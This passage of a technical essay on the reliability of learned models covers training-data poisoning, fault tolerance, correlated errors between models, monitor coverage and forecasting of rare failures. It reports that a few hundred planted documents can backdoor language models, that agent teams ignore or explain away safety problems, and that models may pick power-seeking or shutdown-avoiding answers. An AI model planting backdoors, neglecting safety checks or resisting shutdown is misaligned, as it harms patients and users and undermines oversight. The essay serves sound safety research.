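This is a practical problem because developers often train one model on another's output. Filtering the data by its content can't solve it, because a reader can't detect the fault by reading the numbers. Developers would have to record which model produced each piece of data and check that model's behavior.

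### Deliberate poisoning

Because training data is hard to inspect, an attacker can plant data that gives a model a backdoor. Such data is a malicious development fault, like the Trojan horses and logic bombs that Avižienis and colleagues describe. Their list of sources of development faults covers the physical world, the developers, their tools, and the production and test facilities. It does not include a stranger who publishes a web page that a developer later collects. Developers of language models train on vast amounts of text from strangers without reading most of it, which few programmers would do with code.

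A few hundred bad documents can introduce a fault even in a very large set of training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted documents in the training data that taught a harmless hidden behavior, producing gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

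Random mislabeling and poisoning therefore call for different measures. The share of bad data, which a developer can estimate from a sample, is a useful guide for random faults but nearly useless for poisoning. If 250 planted documents lie among 250 million, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing even one. Chan and colleagues left poisoning out of their 2022 comparison, noting that defenses against it are often designed to detect the patterns of a deliberate attack and miss ordinary faults. Souly and colleagues' result removes the main reason to expect dilution to protect large models. It does not show that every behavior is as easy to plant as gibberish, which is a simple one, or that the same holds for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion weights.

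### Why clean data is not the counterpart of correct code

If data is a model's source code, clean data should produce a good model, just as correct code produces a correct program. The comparison works best when a fault in the data affects only closely related behaviour. Checking labels prevents the model from learning confusions from wrong labels. Collecting more images of a group helps if someone has identified that group, and filtering can keep the model from learning facts that occur in few documents.

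Inspection fails for the insecure code and the lists of numbers because nothing in the individual examples marked them as harmful. The same code was harmful or harmless depending on the request before it, and the same numbers would have been harmless to a model with a different origin. So whether data is clean depends partly on what surrounds it and which model will learn from it.

Lines of code interact, as training examples do, and a program can fail even if each line looks right. But the rules of the programming language determine what the lines do together, so a programmer can work out the result before running the program. No one can yet do the same for a dataset. Even with 60,000 flawless images, the random starting weights would still affect which people the detector misses, and the supplier would have to test the detector to find out.

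## Do monitors and redundant models keep faults from causing failures?

If a supplier can neither remove the detector's weakness nor rule out another, the carmaker can still try to keep a miss from causing a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on the car's architecture for this rather than the detector. Whether this works depends on how often another component detects the miss, and on whether that component fails on the same people as the detector.

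### Detecting errors and recovering from them

In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, recovery from a detected error usually begins with *error handling*, which removes the error by rollback, rollforward or compensation. *Fault handling* then keeps the fault from causing more errors.

| Part of fault tolerance | In an ordinary computer | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Compare two results, or check whether one is plausible | Compare the detector's output with radar |
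| Rollback | Return to a state saved before the error | Restore an agent's files from a saved copy and let it try again |
| Rollforward | Move to a new state from which the system can continue | Slow the car to walking pace |
| Compensation | Use redundant information to get the right result despite the error | Let several models vote |
| Fault handling | Isolate the faulty part and switch to a spare | Stop using the detector at dusk and rely on another sensor |

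Rollback suits faults that are gone by the second attempt, such as a cosmic ray. The detector's weights are frozen, so it gives the same image the same score every time. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a second attempt may turn out differently. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, reports that a model makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth only

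N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and even a thousand are worth no more than 3.3. Rollback also restores only what someone has saved. An agent can get its files back, but it can't unsend an email.

*Masking* is compensation that a system applies whether or not it has detected an error. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual loss of redundancy. If a car's radar catches every pedestrian its detector misses, nobody will notice that the detector is getting worse until the radar fails too. The car should therefore record each disagreement between the two, even when it brakes in time.

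Some software teams already use these methods. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed five experienced software architects. The architects described checks on a model's inputs, limits on its outputs, and default answers for when the model fails. However, developers and their customers often lacked the knowledge to apply such methods, and fault tolerance played a small and vague role in practice.

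### Copies and separate designs

Voting among three identical computers masks a broken chip because chips wear out separately. If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a flight, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. But just as three copies of the bank's program share the leap-year bug, three copies of the detector would share its weakness, and all three would miss the same wheelchair user. Myllyaho and colleagues omitted voting among copies of one model from the methods they discussed with the architects because they couldn't see what it would add.

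Identical copies can help with elusive development faults, according to Avižienis and colleagues, because a retry rarely reproduces the conditions that activated the fault. Solid faults require separately designed versions, an approach called *design diversity*. The carmaker could buy detectors from two suppliers with different networks and different training images. If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians, multiplying the rates gives the share that both miss (0.01%) only if the detectors fail independently.

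### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions developed independently do not fail independently. Of all the teams that might build a version to the same specification, a share q(x) would produce one that fails on input x. This share varies because some inputs are harder than others. A version picked at random fails with probability E[q], the average of q(x) over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

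Now pick two versions at random, each without regard to the other. On a particular input x, both fail with probability q(x) × q(x). The average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q),

because the variance of q is by definition E[q²] − (E[q])². Independence would give only the first term, (E[q])². The versions therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. The teams need not copy from each other or even use the same textbooks. It is enough that some inputs defeat more teams than others.

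For the pedestrian detector, suppose that 40% of the detectors that suppliers might deliver would miss any given wheelchair user at dusk, and 0.2% would miss any other pedestrian. Wheelchair users at dusk make up 2% of encounters. Then

E[q] = 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01,

E[q²] = 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032.

Two detectors would miss the same 0.32% of pedestrians, 32 times the share expected if their misses were independent. The second detector would still catch about two thirds of the pedestrians the first misses, but the carmaker expected it to catch 99%.

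The probability of missing a person also depends on how the car combines the outputs. With three detectors and a majority vote, the car misses a person when at least two detectors do, which has probability 3q² − 2q³.

| Arrangement | Wheelchair users at dusk missed | Others missed | All missed | All missed if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 40% | 0.2% | 1% | 1% |
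| Two, and the car brakes if either detects someone | 16% | 0.0004% | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| Three, with a majority vote | 35% | 0.001% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The vote nearly eliminates misses among other pedestrians but hardly helps wheelchair users. If 60% of detectors missed them, the vote would raise the miss rate to 65%. Braking whenever either detector finds someone prevents more misses, but the car will also brake for either detector's false alarms.

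*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieves. If three detectors failed independently, voting would reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%. It actually reduces the rate to 0.7%, so the redundancy effectiveness is about 30%.

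The figure of 0.32% is based on the assumption that all wheelchair users at dusk are equally hard to detect. Suppose instead that every detector misses the same 80 of the 200 in the test, perhaps because their wheelchairs are black, and finds the other 120. One detector would still miss 40% of them, but two detectors would both miss about 0.8% of all pedestrians, so the second would add almost nothing. A test of one detector can't distinguish these cases. The carmaker has to test two on the same images and count the people both miss.

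Diversity works better when the two components find different things hard. If they come from different methods, with difficulties q_A and q_B, then

P(both fail) = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The covariance is zero if one detector is equally likely to miss everyone, and negative if one does best where the other does worst. Radar does not need light, so at dusk it complements a camera better than a second camera would. A second camera still needs light, even if it uses a different network.

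### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

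But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program, and that students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. The researchers did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were strikingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this, since q(x) is high where the problem is hard.

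Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Even among pairs of flawed programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

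Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, not much more than the average group of three. The worst group failed 419 times because voting can't remove a mistake that most of a group's members share.

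### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

The agents in that experiment wrote ordinary programs, but other researchers have compared the answers that language models give directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

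This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the E[q²] of Eckhardt and Lee. System designers still need it, because comparing the models' answers reveals a problem when the wrong answers differ but suggests that all is well when they match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that accurate models would not inflate simply by both being right. They calculate

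κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The measure takes account of the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

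Similar mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The likely mechanism, which Kim and colleagues found, is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

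More recent results vary with the task, but all of them show shared errors:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Multiple-choice questions on law | Models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates | The errors of two models have an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values |
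| Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | Mathematics problems | All 67 models are wrong on 5.2% of the problems |

In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. The study of numerical estimates found no clear sign that models from the same family erred together more than others, so using models from different developers may help less than hoped.

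By Chen's figure, all the models fail on 5.2% of the problems, so a system that selects one of their answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can be right on at most 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1–2.3%. The observed rate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but its 95% interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above that prediction.

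Pairwise figures can mislead in this way even with only four questions and three models, each wrong on two questions. Suppose model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, B on 1 and 3, and C on 1 and 4. Each pair shares one mistake, as we'd expect if their mistakes were independent, yet all three fail on question 1. If C is instead wrong on 2 and 3, each pair still shares one mistake, but the three never all fail on the same question. A carmaker with three detectors therefore has to count the people all three miss, because it can't infer that number from pairwise comparisons.

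Adding more models does not remove the problem of correlated errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate of a majority vote as the number of models grows without limit. In its statistical model, each member's error depends partly on a hidden factor common to all of them. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation due to this factor is 0.3, the error rate of the vote can't fall below about 1%. If the correlation is 0.78, the average Chen measured on the mathematics problems, the minimum is about 7%.

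These studies cover language models, and camera systems may behave differently. Chan and colleagues found that a vote among five different image networks withstood randomly mislabeled training data well. But random mislabeling is a favorable case for voting, since it need not push every network toward the same mistake. If all the suppliers have few images of wheelchair users at dusk, their detectors will probably all be weak at detecting them.

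### Monitors and their coverage

A monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, not produce the right answer. Adelard describes monitors of a model's surroundings, internal state and outputs.

| Monitor | What it checks | How it might catch a missed wheelchair user | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Whether the input is of a kind the model can handle | It flags the image as too dark | The image may resemble thousands of training images of streets at dusk |
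| Health monitor | The model's internal state or confidence | The score is close to the threshold | The detector may be confident that the road is empty |
| Behavior monitor | Whether the output stays within safe limits | A pedestrian present in one frame has vanished in the next | "No pedestrian" is a normal output if the detector never found the person |

An environment monitor needs a description of the conditions in which the model works. A temperature limit is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell from an image whether the lighting is adequate. Engineers can train another model to recognize unfamiliar images, but that model also depends on the training data, so, as Adelard notes, it is hard to assure for the same reasons as the detector. Engineers can also narrow the permitted conditions until a simple instrument can check them. A light sensor could slow the car whenever it gets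 dark, with no need to recognize a wheelchair, but the car would then be slower on every trip at dusk. Where the lighting can be controlled, as in a factory or a nuclear plant, it may be easier to install more lamps.

Health monitors usually depend on the model they are supposed to check. Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Confidence is especially unhelpful for missed objects because, as *TRIM* (2026) explains, a detector that draws boxes around objects may produce no candidate box for an object it misses, and therefore no confidence value. *TRIM* instead monitors activations over time in a detector that uses lidar. Earlier work on such detectors had found the early layers more informative than the last ones, perhaps because they keep more spatial detail. Monitoring activations could reveal some misses that can't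 be seen in the output, but someone still has to learn from examples which activations indicate a problem.

Behavior monitors can be the most independent, because a hand-written rule may be enough. Myllyaho and colleagues mention an electric vehicle whose software limits the speed and steering angle, whatever the learned controller outputs. Such a rule prevents a wild swerve, but it would allow the car to drive at normal speed toward a person it had not detected. Tighter limits catch more errors but also rule out more of the useful behavior the learned model was chosen for.

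Engineers can easily overestimate a monitor's coverage by testing it on ordinary inputs. The second detector from the earlier calculation, if used to check the first, finds 99% of all pedestrians but only 68% of those the first has missed, because these are mostly the hard cases. Its coverage as a monitor is therefore 68% overall, with 60% for wheelchair users at dusk and 99.8% for everyone else. Avižienis and colleagues call this a lack of *failure independence coverage*, meaning that the designers assumed independent failures but common-mode failures occurred. A fault in the monitor's own program would also reduce coverage, but developers could correct it without changing the design.

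The system also needs a way to respond when a monitor raises the alarm. Adelard thinks that a conventional program can seldom take over a task that required machine learning, so control will usually pass to a person. A plant operator may have several minutes to investigate, but a driver who needs two seconds to take over at 50 km/h will have traveled 28 meters in that time.

### Unusual inputs and false alarms

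Much of the research on environment monitors concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognizing inputs unlike those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that such a detector should pick up both sudden and slow changes. A sudden change might be the lights failing in a warehouse where a robot is working, and a slow one might be plants growing around a farm robot. A single image can reveal the lighting failure, but the plant growth may be visible only in statistics collected over weeks.

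Every such detector must trade misses against false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses a common measure of this trade-off. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the detector catches at least 95% of abnormal cases, then count how often it gives an alarm in normal ones. A detector that had learned nothing would give false alarms in about 95% of normal cases. For eight of the benchmark's nine kinds of artificial anomaly, the method that best ranked abnormal cases above normal ones also gave the fewest false alarms. For the ninth, a method with a worse overall ranking gave fewer false alarms, so engineers had to decide whether the ranking or the false alarm rate mattered more to them.

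Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose that one image in a thousand is unusual, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 10% of ordinary images. In 100,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 unusual ones and gives 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a car brakes at every alarm, it will brake too often to be usable, and if a person has to respond, they will soon start ignoring the alarms. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more unusual images.

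The 95% also refers to unusual inputs, whereas the carmaker cares about wrong outputs. The detector may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, making the alarm unnecessary. It may also miss a man in an ordinary coat on an ordinary street, as it did in the test, and the monitor then has nothing unusual to detect. Adelard concludes that engineers shouldn't rely heavily on monitors to catch out-of-distribution errors, and recommends making the model itself more robust.

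### When agents leave the checking to each other

Teams of agents seem to offer an easy way to get redundancy, since several copies of a model can review each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

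Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by one agent. The drop was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, so the drop did not consistently grow with capability.

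Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, which is sensible for an agent with a narrow assignment but left nobody responsible for the whole. A blind spot in the model can't explain the difference, because the single agent had the same weights.

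Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat. The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent but not above it, so the study gives no evidence that nine agents are safer than one agent that checks its own work. The tasks also forced a trade-off between safety and another goal, and teams may behave differently without that trade-off.

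A checker's coverage therefore depends on how often it checks as well as how well it detects errors. If a reviewer would notice 90% of the errors it looked for but examines the whole system only a third of the time, its coverage is 30%. A second reviewer may add no coverage if it assumes the first has already done the job.

### Outputs that are easier to check than to produce

Fault tolerance works best when a check is simpler than the task. In Adelard's example, a model proposes an engineering design and a conventional simulation tests it before anyone builds it. This process can succeed even if most of the model's designs are wrong. If one design in twenty is sound and the check is perfect, engineers can expect to find a sound one in about twenty attempts.

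Such a check also makes shared errors less dangerous. If the problem is too hard for the model, every attempt may contain the same mistake, but the simulation rejects them all, so the engineers know they have no design. If they had used a vote instead, the repeated mistake would have looked like a consensus.

The check has to be very good if the model is poor. Suppose the check accepts every sound design and 1% of the unsound ones, and only 500 of the model's 10,000 proposals are sound. The check then accepts those 500 and 95 of the 9,500 unsound ones, so about one accepted design in six is unsound. If half of the proposals were sound, only about one accepted design in a hundred would be unsound. A more accurate model therefore makes the system safer even when a check screens its proposals.

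The answer "there is no pedestrian in this image" is as hard to check as to produce, because a monitor would have to look for pedestrians itself. A carmaker gains more from a radar-triggered brake than from such a monitor, because the radar only has to detect something solid.

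## Can future failures be forecast from tests?

Before the carmaker sells a car with the detector and the radar brake, it wants to estimate how many people the car will put in danger. This is fault forecasting, and it usually relies on counting failures in tests.

### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

The detector's weights are frozen, so a given image either always produces a miss or never does. Giving it a probability of failure may therefore seem odd, and safety standards have traditionally avoided doing so for software. Burton notes that they attribute malfunctions either to random hardware faults or to systematic errors in the system, hardware or software. Chips wear out at unpredictable times, so engineers estimate a failure rate for them. A bug is present from the start and gives the same wrong result for the same input, so the standards mostly prescribe careful development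 methods instead of a rate.

But nobody knows which input will come next. The bank's day counter is wrong for every loan that runs across a February 29 and right for all the others. If 3% of new loans do so, the program fails on a new loan with probability 0.03, although nothing in the program is random. In general,

failure probability = sum of P(x) over all inputs x on which the system fails,

where P is the operational profile, the same distribution that appears in Burton's acceptance criterion. The fault is systematic, but its activation is random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate for software too.

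*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, calls learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic and classical solutions essentially deterministic. For the detector, chance plays a part only in training, and once the supplier has delivered it, it is as deterministic as the bank's program. A language model usually remains random in use, so even a single input can have a failure probability between 0 and 1.

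### How many tests it takes

Frequent failures are easy to forecast. The detector missed 100 of 10,000 people. If the test images are a random sample of the encounters the car will have, the true miss rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. For wheelchair users at dusk, with 80 misses in 200, the range is about 33% to 47%. A test result of 1% is weak evidence that the detector meets its 1% limit, since the true rate could about equally well be slightly above 1% or slightly below. For the carmaker to be 99% confident that the rate is below 1%, the detector would have had to miss no more than about 77 people.

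Rare failures take far more tests. Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below some limit, engineers need so many tests that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all only 1% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≈ 4.6/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure | Time at one test per second |
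|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 77 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 53 days |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 146 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for the same problem. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. (If every failure probability was equally likely beforehand, the exact figure for n demands is (n + 1)/(2n + 1).) Airliners need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours, so showing this by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running side by side, it would take more than a century. The same difficulty applies to cars. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 99% confidence that a self-driving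 car has fewer than one per billion miles, a carmaker would have to drive it 4.6 billion miles without a fatal accident.

These figures also assume that engineers draw the tests at random from the operational profile, reproduce the real surroundings, and judge each result correctly. The last condition is hard to meet when failures are supposed to be rare. If an annotator and the detector both miss a pedestrian in a dark image, the test counts as a success. If the labels are wrong in one image in a thousand, the tests can't show that the detector misses a pedestrian in only one image in a million.

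If we only count tests and failures, one failure raises the number of tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from about 4,600 to about 6,600. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the increase for this case when they say that the number becomes astronomical once a failure has occurred. A single failure weakens an argument much more if the argument starts from the belief that the system has no faults.

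### What a belief in the absence of faults adds

Airliners fly without 115,000 years of tests because engineers also have evidence from studying the design. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way of combining that evidence with tests. Let c be the probability, before any tests, that the system has no fault and so never fails. Otherwise, assume that it fails on each demand with some fixed probability p. After n successes, the chance that the next 10n demands also succeed is

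[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)¹¹ⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Nobody knows p, so the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. A probability distribution over p could not make the chance any smaller.

| Belief in no faults (c) | Next 10n demands, with no tests | Next 10n demands, after n successes | Next n demands, after n successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.96 | at least 0.99 |
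| 0.5 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.60 | at least 0.83 |
| 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

For c = 0.95, the worst value of p is about 0.24/n. A system with that failure probability passes the n tests 78% of the time, but handles the next 10n demands without failure only 9% of the time. If its failures were much more frequent, the tests would probably have exposed them, and if they were much rarer, they probably wouldn't occur in the next 10n demands. With c = 0, the rule of even odds also no longer holds, because it treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, and here the engineer assumes the worst one.

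Most of the assurance comes from the belief, since tests raise the guaranteed chance of 10n more successes from 0.95 to only 0.96. Tests are more important as a way to disprove the belief, because one failure shows that the system has a fault. After a failure, c is 0 until engineers have found and corrected the fault and justified the belief again.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to explain how an aircraft can enter service. A new type may fly only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough, given the prior belief. The first year's flying then supports a forecast for the second year, and so on. They call this *bootstrapping*. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to it when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, and points out that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about early users,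 but reply that a justified prior belief makes the risk tolerable from the first day. Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but software updates can make it differ.

### Why a learned model can seldom start from that belief

The detector failed 100 times in its test, so c is 0. c is also 0 for most learned components, because they make some mistakes in any test of reasonable size. When tests have found no failures, engineers still need a reason to believe that the component can't fail, and they can't get one by reading the weights.

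One reply is to replace "never fails" with "fails very rarely". Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a model fails on no more than one demand in a million. After 4,600 successes, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of at least 0.92 that the next 46,000 demands will all succeed. This is nearly as good as before, and the model doesn't have to be perfect. But the engineers have to justify the 95%, and to do that from testing alone they would need about 3 million tests without a failure, far more than 4,600.

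They might appeal to experience. If 95 of a supplier's last 100 detectors had failed very rarely, a buyer could reasonably expect the same of the next one. Few suppliers have such a record, and it is much less useful when the next detector has a new architecture or new data. They might also appeal to mathematical proof. For some networks, a program can prove that no small change to a particular image's brightness values will alter the answer. This rules out failures in a tiny region around that image, but an image of the next wheelchair user will fall outside that region.

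A better reply is to rely on a belief about another component. The radar brake has a simple task and a conventional program, so engineers might justify a high c for its software. The detector then affects how often the brake has to act, and the car's safety depends less on beliefs about the detector's weights. The forecast for the car still requires the rate at which the detector and brake fail together, which engineers can't get by multiplying their separate failure rates.

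### Testing around each example

An ordinary test learns one thing from each image: whether the model got it right. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed testing the neighborhood of each image as well, and weighting the results by the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to larger problems. It has four steps:

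1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and estimate the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

The sum estimates the probability that the model misclassifies the next input. The method also gives an upper bound on that probability at a chosen confidence level.

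Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The classifier's mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. Weighting the cells by the operational profile therefore gave an estimated probability of a mistake of 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when every cell counted equally.

However, the classifier got 1.8% of its ordinary test points wrong, more than three times the estimate. If those points were a fair sample of use, their error rate would be an unbiased estimate of the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness, but the way they label cells with no labeled data may also contribute. They treat the model's most common answer in such a cell as correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell would get a perfect score there. They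 acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions. Wheelchair users at dusk are such a region, and with few labeled images of them, many of their cells would be empty. The 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, covers the uncertainty from sampling but not the chance that the labels are wrong.

Images are also harder to test because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of brightness values. For a simulated underwater robot, the researchers used a second network to compress each 256 × 256 pixel image into eight numbers, and estimated the operational profile from those. They then tested randomly chosen neighborhoods around real images instead of all cells. Adversarial training lowered the robot's estimated failure probability. For a real ground vehicle that recognizes traffic signs, adversarial training reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98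 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. They summarize reliability as generalization multiplied by robustness, because a model has to handle both new examples and small changes to old ones.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, study a network that uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft's nose wheel is from the center line of a runway. Almost every estimate is slightly wrong, so counting wrong outputs would be pointless. Asaadi and colleagues instead estimate a probability distribution for the size of the error, which engineers can use to work out how likely the aircraft is to stray beyond a permitted distance.

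### Extrapolating from near failures

A language model may behave well in every test and still misbehave after release, because it answers far more queries then. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast some of these failures before any has occurred. A language model's answers are partly random, so for each test query they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. A query that has produced only harmless answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

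Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k),

where A and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest values in the test and then extend the line. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top hundredth reach an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the top thousandth reach 0.1%.

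| One query in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. The developer can therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behavior about one time in fifty, although no test query had a probability close to that. Many low probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

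To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely models were to give away harmful information. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst.

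They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose harmful answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that increased its power or kept it from being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability of a harmful answer was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the harmful answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.14. The questions were artificial and had two options each, and a model that picks an answer from a list may act differently when doing real work.

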